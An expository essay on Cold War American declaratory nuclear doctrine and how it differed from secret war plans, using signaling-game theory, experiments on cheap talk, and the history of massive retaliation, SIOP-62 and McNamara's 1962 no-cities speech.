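# Declaratory Nuclear Doctrine as Public Communication Aimed at the Adversary

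## Declared doctrine and war plans: the basic distinction

Declaratory nuclear policy is what a government tells its public, its allies and its adversaries about when and how it would use its nuclear weapons. The war plan is a separate, normally secret document in which military staffs assign specific weapons to specific targets and work out the timing. The two can agree closely or hardly at all. A president may promise restraint while bomber crews hold orders for a general attack, or may threaten a general attack that few in the government expect to launch. During the Cold War, American officials made such statements knowing that Soviet analysts would read them. Historians can now compare many of those statements with the plans of the time because the United States has declassified much of its planning papers.

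Discussions of the distinction usually start with an article Paul Nitze published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1956. Nitze, who had directed the State Department's Policy Planning Staff until 1953, pointed out that people used the word "policy" for two different things. "Action" policy meant the guidelines that would actually govern what the country did in a given contingency, and "declaratory" policy meant statements officials made for their political and psychological effect. The article also draws a comparison with chess, which *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, quotes at length. Nitze wrote that the "atomic queens" may never take a piece, yet their position may decide which side can safely advance a pawn. If we extend his comparison, a declaration is a player's remark about what he will do with the queen. The opponent can disbelieve the remark but still has to take the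 position of the pieces into account.

### Four kinds of nuclear policy

By the 1970s officials had split Nitze's "action" policy into three. In 1973 an inter-agency group reviewed American nuclear policy for President Nixon under a study order called NSSM 169. The *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, distinguishes declaratory policy from employment, acquisition and deployment policy. Njolstad's history *In Search of Superiority* (1994) uses the same four categories for the whole Cold War and gives an example of each from the Truman years.

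| Kind of policy | What it covers | Under Truman, to 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaratory | What the government says about nuclear use | No advance statement of when the president would order an attack |
| Employment | How planners target existing weapons and would use them in war | At first, one massive air strike on some twenty Soviet cities; from 1949, also strikes on Soviet nuclear forces and on armies moving toward Western Europe |
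| Acquisition | The criteria for deciding which weapons to buy, and how many | Three orders to expand production of bomb material, while the stockpile grew from about 100 bombs to over 1,000 |
| Deployment | Where forces and warheads stand, especially overseas | Until 1950, all bombs in civilian custody, for release only on the president's order |

War plans can fail to match the actual arsenal even when no public statement is involved. Truman refused to tell his military planners exactly how many bombs the country had, so several war plans listed far more targets than there were weapons to hit them.

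The declaratory-employment gap is the difference between declaratory policy and employment policy. The NSSM 169 working group described a version of it in which the public still supposed that American retaliation would fall on Soviet population and industry, administration statements named no targets, and the plan focused mainly on the enemy's military forces. An attentive reader in Moscow could therefore have adopted the popular belief or found the official statements vague without learning what the plan targeted.

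Njolstad argues against studying declarations in isolation. Policymakers widely believed that a doctrine deterred Moscow only to the extent that Moscow thought the United States had the will and the means to carry it out, which makes the forces and plans part of the message. He concedes that this belief is extremely difficult to disprove, even in retrospect. The working group also acknowledged that no one was certain "or even highly confident" of knowing what would deter the Soviet Union or China.

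### The basic terms

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the enemy expect to lose too much by it. Under counterforce targeting, planners aim at the enemy's military forces, above all the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry his nuclear weapons. Under city targeting, they aim at his population and industry. The choice also affects timing. Missiles are worth hitting before they are launched, so a force built to destroy them gives its owner some reason to shoot early, whereas cities can still be hit after the enemy has attacked.

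A first strike is the opening nuclear attack on an enemy that also has nuclear weapons, and a second strike is that enemy's reply with whatever has survived. Pre-emption is a first strike launched in the belief that the other side is about to launch its own. In *Beyond Deterrence*, Gavin describes second-strike survivability as the ability to inflict unacceptable destruction even after absorbing a nuclear first strike. According to the theory he summarizes, nobody can win a full-scale nuclear war against a country with that ability.

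Extended deterrence means deterring attacks on allies as well as on oneself, and it has been a large part of U.S. nuclear deterrence. Gavin doubts that an invasion of the American homeland would become any more likely if the country scrapped all its strategic nuclear weapons tomorrow, since it has an ocean on either side and weak neighbors. The country's most dangerous nuclear crises concerned Korea, Berlin and Cuba. A threat to risk one's own capital for an ally's needs far more explanation than a threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own, which is probably one reason American officials have talked about nuclear doctrine as much as they have.

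Two American documents illustrate the difference between declared doctrine and war plans. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, the plan for strategic nuclear war from 1960 on, was among the government's most closely held secrets. The posture statement was the secretary of defense's annual report to Congress in support of the military budget, and the Pentagon released a version of it to the public. The National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified records, uses "posture" broadly in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020) to include the size of the forces, control over the weapons, the means of delivering them and the plans for targeting them.

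### Massive retaliation: a doctrine for the adversary to hear

Truman followed his advisers' 1948 recommendation that the government make no official declaration in advance about using atomic weapons. Eisenhower's administration did declare a policy. On January 12, 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told a luncheon at the Council on Foreign Relations that the country would now rely chiefly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly", with weapons and in places of its own choosing. Dulles did not mention nuclear weapons specifically, Njolstad notes, but the meaning was plain enough. Even a small conventional attack on an ally or an overseas base might bring a devastating nuclear strike on Soviet and Chinese bases, factories and cities. The doctrine soon became known as "massive retaliation".

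The threat of massive retaliation was meant to deter by being announced. *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a March 1954 critique reproduced on the website Teaching American History, presents the reasoning fairly before attacking it. The argument was that no sane government would start a local war if it knew that its cities and industries would be reduced to rubble, so announcing the threat should remove the need to carry it out.

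According to the critique, this reasoning held only for a country with a monopoly of atomic weapons, or at least a vast superiority in them. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949. A government that could retaliate in turn might judge a local gain, in Central Europe for instance, to be worth the risk. The doctrine also shifted money and emphasis away from conventional forces, which left a president facing a small attack with fewer options. He could do nothing or drop the bomb, but fighting locally, as in Korea, would be harder. The threat also offered no protection against dangers such as a communist revolution in Italy or Indochina, which nobody could answer by bombing Moscow.

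Nitze was at the luncheon and, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, was flabbergasted. In a memorandum he circulated to friends, he objected that the United States had a practical monopoly of deliverable atomic bombs in 1950, yet Stalin still approved the attack on South Korea. He compared Dulles to someone who decides that a town cannot afford enough policemen and can rely instead on the ability to burn it down. The Korean example is weaker than Nitze made it. Truman had not explicitly threatened nuclear retaliation for an attack on South Korea, so the invasion shows that owning the bombs was not enough, but not whether an announcement would have helped. Nitze's point about proportion does not depend on Korea. An adversary may well doubt a threat to destroy everything in response to something small, and this is the objection that later doctrines tried hardest to meet.

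Moscow was also only one audience for Dulles's speech. Any public statement about nuclear use reaches the adversary, the country's allies, its legislature, its voters and its own armed forces, and all of them reacted to this one. Congress and the allies wanted to know who would decide on "instant retaliation", and officials assured them that it would need their consent. Army and Navy spokesmen insisted that conventional weapons still mattered. They had reason to worry, because the administration was eliminating three active Army divisions and cutting naval personnel by 100,000. For taxpayers, the speech stressed cost. *Observations on Massive Retaliation* counts at least fifteen references to the comparative cost of alternative policies in about 3,500 words, and quotes the London *Times* as finding the economic motive easy to see but the strategic change hard to find.

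The reassurances also weakened the threat, because retaliation that waits for allied consent is not instant. Dulles himself soon acknowledged that how his formula applied would depend on the facts of each case. Soviet officials could read all of this in the newspapers along with the original threat. Gavin sees the same tension throughout American nuclear strategy, which has been directed at allies, adversaries and neutrals at once, with missions that often conflict.

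### The first SIOP

Almost none of these listeners could compare the speech with a war plan. The makers of the first SIOP, in 1960, set up a special category of secrecy, "Extremely Sensitive Information", to limit who could see it. The earliest press reference that the National Security Archive has found is in a December 1973 *New York Times* article by Seymour Hersh.

By the late 1950s, regional commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific also had nuclear weapons, which had once been the job of the Air Force's Strategic Air Command alone, and different commands were planning to hit the same places. Eisenhower's government therefore ordered one target list and one plan. In February 1960 he approved the idea of an "optimum mix", an attack on both military and urban-industrial targets. The secretary of defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) approved the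 resulting plan that December. It was called SIOP-62, for fiscal year 1962, and took effect in April 1961.

*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of the briefing that the Joint Chiefs prepared for President Kennedy that September, describes how the planners began with more than 80,000 potential targets, cut these to 3,729 installations, and grouped the installations around 1,060 aiming points. With about fifteen minutes' warning, the forces on alert could launch 1,004 missiles and aircraft carrying 1,685 weapons. With fourteen hours or more to prepare, the full force came to 2,244 missiles and aircraft and 3,267 weapons. The plan's fourteen options differed in how much preparation time the forces had, and none was designed for a smaller war.

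The parts of the attack depended on one another. Ballistic missiles would arrive first, then aircraft from forward bases, then bombers from the United States, and the early weapons would break down air defenses so that later crews could get through. The plan was therefore, in the briefing's words, "designed for execution as a whole". A president could withhold strikes on the Soviet Union's European satellites, except those on their air defenses, and could in principle order that no weapon strike a city directly. But the Joint Chiefs warned that executing only part of the plan would involve "grave risks", and that they had no effective means of reworking it quickly once the order had gone out.

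Cities were a substantial part of the plan. The National Security Archive counts at least 130 in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries among the targets. The planners' damage criteria called for three 80-kiloton weapons on a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had wrecked in 1945. Working from a senior admiral's papers, the journalist Fred Kaplan found an estimate that a strike by the full force would kill 285 million Russians and Chinese. The Archive's later *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives a lower estimate of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish dead. Such official estimates were probably too low, because the planners counted mainly blast and gave little weight to fire. Eisenhower said after his first report on the plan that it "frighten[ed] the devil out of me."

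Dulles's speech was consistent with SIOP-62 on the scale of a nuclear attack, but not on how much choice the president would have. Dulles had promised retaliation at places of America's choosing, while the commandant of the Marine Corps complained that the plan attacked a single list of communist countries without distinguishing those at war with the United States from those that were not. A Soviet reader who took the threat of massive retaliation literally would have had a fair idea of the size of the attack but would have overestimated the president's control over it.

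Kennedy inherited that plan. Over the next thirteen years his administration and its successors put three further doctrines before the world:

- **1962:** Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, makes a public offer at Ann Arbor, Michigan, to spare cities.
- **From about 1964:** assured destruction becomes the declared standard of how much nuclear force is enough.
- **1974:** James Schlesinger, Nixon's secretary of defense, announces limited nuclear options, which are plans for small strikes meant to end a war early while larger ones wait in reserve.

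## How a public statement can change an adversary's expectations

Soviet leaders had to estimate how likely an American president was to go to nuclear war over Berlin, and American officials wrote public doctrine partly to change that estimate. Economists study such problems as signaling games. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard version, in which a sender knows something about himself that the receiver does not, such as how determined he is. Economists call this private fact the sender's "type". The sender chooses a message, and the receiver revises his belief about the type and then acts.

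The receiver updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. He multiplies his prior probability for each type by the chance that such a type would send the message, then divides by the sum of these products over all types. If every type would send the message, his probabilities do not change, however solemn the wording.

### A threat worked through with numbers

An attacker gains G if the defender does not retaliate and suffers a net loss of C if the defender carries out a threat to retaliate. If the attacker assigns probability q to the threat being real, attacking has an expected return of (1 − q)G − qC, so it is worthwhile whenever q is below G/(G + C). Sagan (2000) states much the same condition in *The Commitment Trap*: deterrence succeeds if the harm from punishment, multiplied by the estimated probability of suffering it, exceeds the expected gain.

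With G = 1 and C = 4, the threshold is 0.2. Suppose the attacker thinks that only one in ten governments in the defender's position would carry out the threat. Then q = 0.1 and an attack gains him 0.5 on average, so he attacks.

Suppose the defender now publishes a doctrine threatening retaliation. The government gives up nothing by publishing it and nobody can hold the government to it, so the doctrine is cheap talk. A government that is bluffing will publish the same threat as one that means to retaliate, because it wants to avoid the attack just as much. The attacker knows this, so the doctrine doesn't change its expectations and q stays at 0.1.

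Sobel's general result is that, in equilibrium, costless messages cannot lead a receiver to treat types of sender differently if all the types want the same response from him. Equilibrium here means that neither side could do better by changing its own behavior alone. Farrell and Rabin (1996) illustrate the result in *Cheap Talk* with a job applicant who wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability. She will say she is able either way, so the employer learns nothing by asking.

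A threat needs to come with a signal that bluffers are less likely to send than serious governments are. If every serious government sends the signal and a share s of bluffers send it too, the attacker's belief that the government is serious rises from 0.1 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9s).

| Share of bluffers who also send the signal | Attacker's belief that the threat is real | Average return from attacking |
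|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | +0.50 |
| 75% | 0.13 | +0.35 |
| 50% | 0.18 | +0.09 |
| 44% | 0.20 | about 0 |
| 25% | 0.31 | −0.54 |
| 0% | 1.00 | −4.00 |

The attack is no longer worthwhile once s, the share of bluffers who send the signal, falls to about 0.44, so the signal only has to deter a little over half of them. This threshold depends heavily on the attacker's starting belief. An attacker who began at 0.02 would hold back only if no more than about 8 percent of bluffers were willing to send the signal.

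The same arithmetic explains both the appeal and the weakness of massive retaliation. Raising C to 99 lowers the threshold to 0.01, so even a slight chance of retaliation should be enough to deter an attack. But Nitze's objection about proportion still applies, because an attacker who puts that chance at only 0.005 will attack anyway. A smaller threat, such as the limited options that Schlesinger announced in 1974, is easier to believe but less frightening. If C falls from 99 to 4, the smaller threat will deter this attacker only if his estimate of the chance of retaliation rises from 0.005 to 0.2.

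Words alone can sometimes convey a little more than this. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that a threat between states can cause a breach in relations that extends well beyond the issue. A government that cares little about the issue then has a reason not to threaten over it, so s drops below one even though sending the message does the sender no direct harm. This effect is probably stronger between governments with friendly relations to lose than it was between Washington and Moscow, which were already planning for war with each other.

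### Costly signals and indices

A costly signal is a message or act that a bluffer would find too burdensome to copy. The textbook example is education. In Michael Spence's model of the labor market, as Sobel describes it, able workers find it easier to get a degree than less able ones do, so an employer who cannot observe ability can infer it from the degree. This is wasteful because, in the standard model, all but the least able workers have to get more education than they would if the employer could observe their ability.

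*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat credible. A leader can sink costs by spending money in advance, for instance to mobilize troops. He can also tie his hands, typically by committing himself in front of voters who would punish him for backing down. Political scientists call that punishment "audience costs". The money for the troops is spent whether or not anyone challenges him, but he suffers audience costs only if he breaks his commitment, so a leader who truly intends to fight expects never to face them.

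In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. That risk could arise because a leader who has made backing down more damaging to himself may end up fighting over something he would otherwise have conceded. Fearon also admits to a puzzle, since the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

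The economist Thomas Schelling had worked out the idea of tied hands in the 1950s. The political scientist Dan Reiter lists some of the methods that Schelling and others described, including binding alliance treaties, small forces stationed where they would be caught up in the fighting, and giving a mad leader or a computer the power to start a war. A published doctrine can also tie a government's hands, but only if somebody would notice a breach and penalize the government for it. The whole world would have noticed if the United States had failed to defend Berlin, but hardly anyone could have noticed if a secret target list departed from a speech about targets. Statements about *whether* the country would fight were therefore easier to make binding than statements about *how* it would fight, which make up much of nuclear doctrine.

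Robert Jervis examined the problem from the observer's perspective in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of his work, summarizes his distinction between signals and indices. Signals are statements of intention that an actor can make "on the cheap". Indices are evidence about how the actor will behave that is too burdensome, or too much a part of what he is, to fake.

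A doctrine is a signal in this sense, while bombers, missiles and alert rates come closer to being indices. A Soviet observer could not see the best index of American targeting, the SIOP, because it was secret. He could count the forces, but a bomber that can reach an airfield can usually reach the city next to it, so the count was better evidence of American strength than of American intentions.

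During the war in Ukraine, observers had to distinguish signals from indices in Russian conduct. Voice of America and other media suggested that Russian leaders had made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty First Century* rejects that count because most of the statements were frightening allusions or gestures, with no change in the operational status of nuclear forces. The exception came in late September and early October 2022, when public and secretly collected evidence indicated that Russian commanders were setting the stage for a possible nuclear detonation.

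### Why a vague statement can be informative

Both governments wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but the threat model treats them only as opponents. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzed talk between parties whose interests partly overlap, and its result helps explain why so much official language about nuclear weapons is imprecise.

Let t, a number between 0 and 1, stand for how far the United States would go to protect some interest, and suppose the adversary considers all values equally likely. The adversary wants to set his level of caution at t. The United States wants it somewhat higher, at t + b, but not much higher, because an adversary who badly overestimates American resolve may become alarmed and strike first. Exact statements of t cannot be credible, because American officials would add b to the figure if the adversary believed it, and if he discounted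 it by some amount, they would add that amount as well.

Coarse statements can give the adversary a little true information without giving the United States a reason to lie. If b is 0.1 and the only messages are "we care somewhat" and "we care greatly", then in equilibrium the United States sends the first when t is below 0.3 and the second when t is above it. The adversary responds with the middle of the indicated range, 0.15 or 0.65. A government at 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. A government at 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does not gain by exaggerating.

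With these numbers, the parties can sustain at most two messages, and once b reaches 0.25, the sender's messages carry no information. In general, the closer the two sides' interests are, the more precise the sender's messages can be. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

### Promising restraint

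A doctrine may also contain an offer, such as McNamara's at Ann Arbor in 1962 to spare Soviet cities if the Soviets spared American ones. While a threat makes the adversary wonder what kind of government he faces, an offer makes him wonder about that government's plans, which may depend on what it expects him to do.

The game theorist Robert Aumann published an influential objection to promises of this kind in 1990. Farrell and Rabin present it as a story about two hunters, each of whom can join the other in hunting a stag or go after rabbits alone. Here are the same payoffs with the choices relabeled, the row government's payoff first:

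| | Other side spares cities | Other side attacks cities |
|---|---|---|
| **Spare cities** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Attack cities** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Nobody would score the mutual destruction of cities at 7 out of 9, but Aumann's objection depends only on the order of the payoffs. There are two stable outcomes, because a government does best to spare cities if the other side spares them, and to attack cities if the other side attacks them. Both governments prefer mutual restraint, and one might expect a promise to produce it.

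Aumann argued that a promise of restraint "conveys no information about what the players will do", as Charness (2000) quotes him in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, because a government will make the promise whether it intends to spare cities or attack them. In both cases it wants the other side to spare cities. It then gets 9 instead of 0 if it spares cities itself, and 8 instead of 7 if it attacks them.

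Farrell and Rabin use two terms that help explain the difficulty. A message is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to carry it out once he thinks the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if he wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The promise to spare cities is self-committing here but not self-signaling.

They accept that the objection has force but suspect that talk would still "do a good deal" to bring the hunters together. A speaker who expects the listener to believe him does best by keeping his word, and a listener who understands this has some reason to believe him. They also point to price-fixing. A firm that invites a rival to cut output wants the rival to accept even if the firm itself plans to cheat, so the invitation is not self-signaling either. Yet antitrust law forbids such conversations because lawmakers think they work.

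How strongly a government must believe the promise depends on the payoffs. With the numbers above, restraint is the better choice only if the government is at least seven-eighths sure that the other side will reciprocate. The threshold is that high mainly because one-sided restraint scores 0. But a government whose own cities are gone may gain little from destroying the enemy's, and if one-sided restraint scored 6, an even chance of reciprocity would be enough. If a government instead did better by attacking cities even when the other side spared them, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The promise would then not even be self-committing, and Farrell and Rabin agree that talk could not help.

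Charness tested the dispute on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all students. They played ten rounds for small sums, with changing, anonymous partners. In the main version, one player marked "I intend to play A" or "I intend to play B" on a slip of paper, and then both players chose a move. B was the risky, cooperative move.

| Version of the experiment | Senders who promised cooperation | Pairs in which both cooperated |
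|---|---|---|
| Message first, then choice | 95% | 86% |
| Sender chooses first, then sends the message | 82% | 38% |
| No messages | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 2% |

Aumann's conjecture plainly fails in the first version. The second version, in which the speaker chose his move before speaking, is more relevant to nuclear doctrine. Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's criticism would be compelling under that condition, and Charness found that cooperation collapsed in some groups. His most cautious statistical test could not distinguish these results from play without messages. A Soviet reader of an American speech about targeting was in a similar position to the listeners in the second version, because he had every reason to assume that a war plan already existed.

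Clark, Kay and Sefton's *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997) reported results closer to Aumann's view. Both players sent messages, and 81 percent of the messages promised cooperation, but players cooperated only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages. When Charness used the same payoffs with a single written message, both players cooperated in 84 percent of pairs. Promises that cross may be harder to trust than one clear promise, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Neither experiment closely resembles nuclear war, where the two sides would not have ten rounds to learn how the other behaves.

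Adversaries who agree on restraint in general can still fail to agree on the terms. Farrell and Rabin discuss a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. Arguing over which to attend can use up much of what they would gain by agreeing. A rule that permits attacks on missiles but forbids attacks on cities favors whichever side has more missiles, and the weaker side can see that.

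Schelling studied how governments at war can bargain when they may have no chance to argue about terms. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalls a senior scholar who had always supposed that conflict and common interest were separable, and who learned from the book that they could be parts of one structure. Wartime enemies have both, and they can bargain tacitly by choosing limits that each expects the other to recognize. A husband and wife who lose each other in a department store head for a spot that both will think of. Similarly, a retreating army can fall back to a river without leading the enemy to expect a further retreat, because the river is an obvious place to stop.

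Farrell and Rabin find the emphasis on tacit coordination surprising, since people who need to coordinate can usually talk and so choose something better than the most obvious option. The two views are compatible in the case of nuclear war, because governments can talk beforehand but may be unable to once bombs are falling on their headquarters. A peacetime speech can mark a line, such as the one between military bases and cities, that both sides remember later. It would do this even if nobody believed the speaker's promise to respect the line, because both sides must be able to recognize a limit before they can decide to keep to it.

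### The commitment trap

A threat can also change the speaker's own position. Sagan's article concerns "calculated ambiguity", the American practice of hinting at nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack. He lists five things that determine whether an adversary believes such a threat: the interests at stake, the military losses from counter-retaliation, the leader's general reputation, the legitimacy of the response, and the damage to reputation from failing to follow through. An adversary can estimate the first four in advance and will discount anything a president says about them as an obvious attempt at pressure. A new threat should affect only the fifth, by putting the president's reputation at risk and so making him more likely to carry it out.

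A costly signal deters by helping the attacker tell which governments would retaliate and which are bluffing, whereas Sagan's mechanism commits some of the bluffers to retaliating. In the earlier example, one government in ten would have retaliated even without the threat, and the attacker would be deterred only if he believed that two in ten would. The threat therefore has to commit only one bluffer in nine, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But the attacker's belief rises because the actual chance of retaliation has doubled. If he attacks anyway, through miscalculation or because a subordinate acts without orders, the defender is twice as likely to launch a nuclear strike as he would have been without the threat. Sagan calls this the commitment trap.

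His main evidence is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. The wording was vague, but after the missiles turned up in October he felt bound by it. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he told his advisers, adding that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks. The action he felt compelled to take, however, was conventional.

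The 1991 Gulf War is harder to interpret. President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, for destroying Kuwait's oil installations, or for terrorism against the coalition. Bush had privately ruled out nuclear retaliation. Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons, and a former head of Iraqi military intelligence later attributed this to fear of an American nuclear response. Sagan is suspicious of such accounts, partly because it suited the regime to look like a victim of nuclear threats. He also notes that Iraq set fire to the oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks, so the letter did not prevent two of the three acts it covered. Because Bush and his colleagues described their bluff in their memoirs, a later president may feel that he has to be more explicit for adversaries to take him seriously.

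### Survey experiments on nuclear threats

A team at Charles University in Prague tested whether voters would punish a president for an empty nuclear threat. The experiment used 1,001 American adults, recruited online with quotas for gender and party. Participants read social media posts by a fictional President Smith during a crisis with North Korea. One group saw only an announcement that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. A second group also saw an ambiguous threat of an "absolutely overwhelming and devastating" response, with all military options on the table. A third saw an explicit threat to use the country's nuclear arsenal.

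All participants then read that North Korea had attacked Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. The posts that followed were randomly assigned, with half announcing a nuclear response and half a conventional one. Participants rated the president's handling of the crisis on a seven-point scale and their own preference for using nuclear weapons on a four-point scale.

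When the president responded conventionally, participants' ratings after an ambiguous threat were not significantly different from their ratings after no threat (p = 0.627). They rated a president who had made an explicit threat significantly lower than one who had made an ambiguous threat (p < 0.001). After an ambiguous threat, participants also disapproved more of a president who used nuclear weapons than of one who did not (p < 0.001), the opposite of what we would expect if such threats led voters to punish presidents for not using nuclear weapons. Neither type of threat increased participants' support for nuclear use.

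In a follow-up, 151 people thought a nuclear response was about equally likely after either threat, so participants probably had not missed the nuclear hint in the ambiguous wording. The public apparently understands the hint but does not treat it as a promise.

By Fearon's logic, an ambiguous threat is therefore a weak signal because it exposes the president to little domestic punishment, while an explicit one exposes him to some. The finding weakens Sagan's account of Cuba less than it may seem to. When Kennedy explained why he had to act, he and General Maxwell Taylor talked about American credibility in Berlin and elsewhere. They were worried about what foreign governments would think, which the experiment did not measure. Also, if a president believes that voters will punish him for backing down, he will feel bound by his words even if he is wrong about the voters. In the experiment,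 "backing down" meant a conventional military strike, and a president who did nothing might have fared worse.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) studied how people in a threatened country judge nuclear threats. They asked British members of Parliament and two representative samples of the British public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, and varied how Russia would carry out its nuclear threat. They argued that an explicit threat backed by an automated launch system should be more credible than an ambiguous one or one that leaves the decision to humans, because automation removes the chance to reconsider. All three samples gave at least some support to the idea that automation makes a threat more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent across measures.

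Surveys of citizens can reasonably measure audience costs, because citizens would impose them, but these surveys are a poor guide to how a leader under attack would decide or what his opponent would infer. Experiments on officials provide some of the missing evidence. One set presented nuclear scenarios to British parliamentarians and to British and American government employees, and varied what they learned about public opinion. In a scenario of retaliation for a North Korean nuclear attack, public opinion swayed the British government employees but had no statistically significant effect on the parliamentarians or the Americans. In another, where India threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, all the groups found the threat more credible when the Indian public supported nuclear use. Foreign officials therefore seem to consider a country's public opinion when they judge its threats.

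Those officials worked for democracies and were answering questionnaires. Nobody ran such an experiment on the Politburo. The models also represent the adversary's belief as a single number, when it may have been several different beliefs. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organizational habits influence which evidence of an enemy's intentions people find credible, and that political leaders and their own intelligence services can therefore be expected to disagree. An American speech could have impressed a Soviet party leader while the general staff continued to judge American intentions by counting missiles.

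## McNamara at Ann Arbor, 1962: a public offer to spare cities

Eight months before Robert McNamara publicly offered to spare Soviet cities, his deputy set out to convince Soviet leaders that the United States was far ahead of them in nuclear weapons and knew it. The offer depended on that lead, because a government that expects to lose most of its bombers and missiles in the first hour of a war can hardly propose to fight slowly and selectively.

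### Gilpatric's speech of October 1961

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Many Americans believed him, and Kennedy's party campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in Moscow's favor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's official history, published in 2011, describes the few intercontinental missiles on Soviet launch pads as laboratory models. By mid-1961, an American intelligence estimate projected growing American superiority.

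Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced the new view on October 21, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. He was speaking to the Business Council, a group of corporate executives, at Hot Springs, Virginia, and Time's *Our Real Strength* carried long excerpts. Gilpatric listed 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refueling in flight, and nuclear delivery vehicles "in the tens of thousands". The last figure included tactical weapons, so it was many times the size of the force committed to SIOP-62. His main claim was that even after a surprise attack, the United States could do at least as much damage as the Soviet Union could do by striking first, so an enemy who provoked retaliation would be committing "an act of self-destruction". He also hinted at how Washington knew when he said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that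 Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts, a line that Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman* reproduces.

In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric said the administration wanted the speech to convince Moscow that it was ready to meet any threat around Berlin, and to persuade its European allies to build up their conventional forces and accept a more flexible strategy. National security adviser McGeorge Bundy and an assistant of McNamara's each drafted parts of the text, Secretary of State Dean Rusk made changes, and Kennedy read it in advance. When asked about the speech's effect, Gilpatric spoke only of the allies. He said he flew to Europe straight afterward and found the British, Italian and West German defense ministers easier to negotiate with.

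Every government wants its enemies to think it strong, so a claim of superiority normally carries little weight. Soviet leaders had two reasons to take Gilpatric's more seriously. They knew how few missiles they had, so they could check half of his comparison. The claim was also awkward for the Kennedy administration. When McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, the White House was "very embarrassed", Gilpatric later told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had just given a House committee estimates that supported the same conclusion. The committee's Democratic chairman telephoned McNamara to complain that Lemnitzer had made Kennedy and the party look like liars.

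Within two days, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defense minister, told the Communist Party congress in Moscow that Gilpatric's threats did not frighten the Soviet Union. On October 30 the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested, of about 50 megatons. Khrushchev had announced that test on October 17, before Gilpatric spoke, and had dropped his year-end deadline for a Berlin settlement in the same address, so neither was a response to Gilpatric. Within a week of the Hot Springs speech, American and Soviet tanks were facing each other in Berlin.

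### From a secret speech to a public one

The strategist William Kaufmann drafted the no-cities message for a closed NATO meeting. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he recalled that he never asked speakers what they wanted to talk about, because they usually gave him a list of unrelated points that couldn't be made into a speech. He gave the draft three themes. The first was that in a nuclear war, the United States would try to attack Soviet forces and spare cities. The second was that British and French weapons would wreck that strategy if they were fired at cities while the Americans were avoiding them, so all three arsenals needed some common control. The third was that the allies should build up their non-nuclear forces.

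The Joint Chiefs and Bundy objected to the draft. McNamara took it to Kennedy, who, according to Kaufmann, said "great". Kaufmann placed the Athens meeting in November 1961 and McNamara later remembered it as April 1962, but NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1962) dates it to May 4 to 6, 1962, with a separate meeting of defense ministers on May 3. Kaufmann, who was not there, heard that the ministers disagreed with much of the speech but discussed it with considerable interest, while Njolstad describes a total lack of enthusiasm.

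McNamara then decided to give a version with the secrets removed as his commencement address at the University of Michigan, in Ann Arbor. Kaufmann thought this "an enormous mistake" and refused to work on it. A committee took over, its prose began to read like *Alice in Wonderland*, and Kaufmann finally agreed to clean it up. He accepted the content but objected to saying in public virtually the same thing McNamara had told allies in a top-secret lecture.

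McNamara gave the speech on June 16, 1962, according to the Joint Chiefs' official history. Two published copies misdate it. *“No Cities” Speech by Sec. of Defense McNamara* (McNamara, 1962) gives July 9, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara’s “No Cities” Speech* (2011) gives June 9. July 9 is impossible because Khrushchev was already complaining about the speech to his colleagues on July 1.

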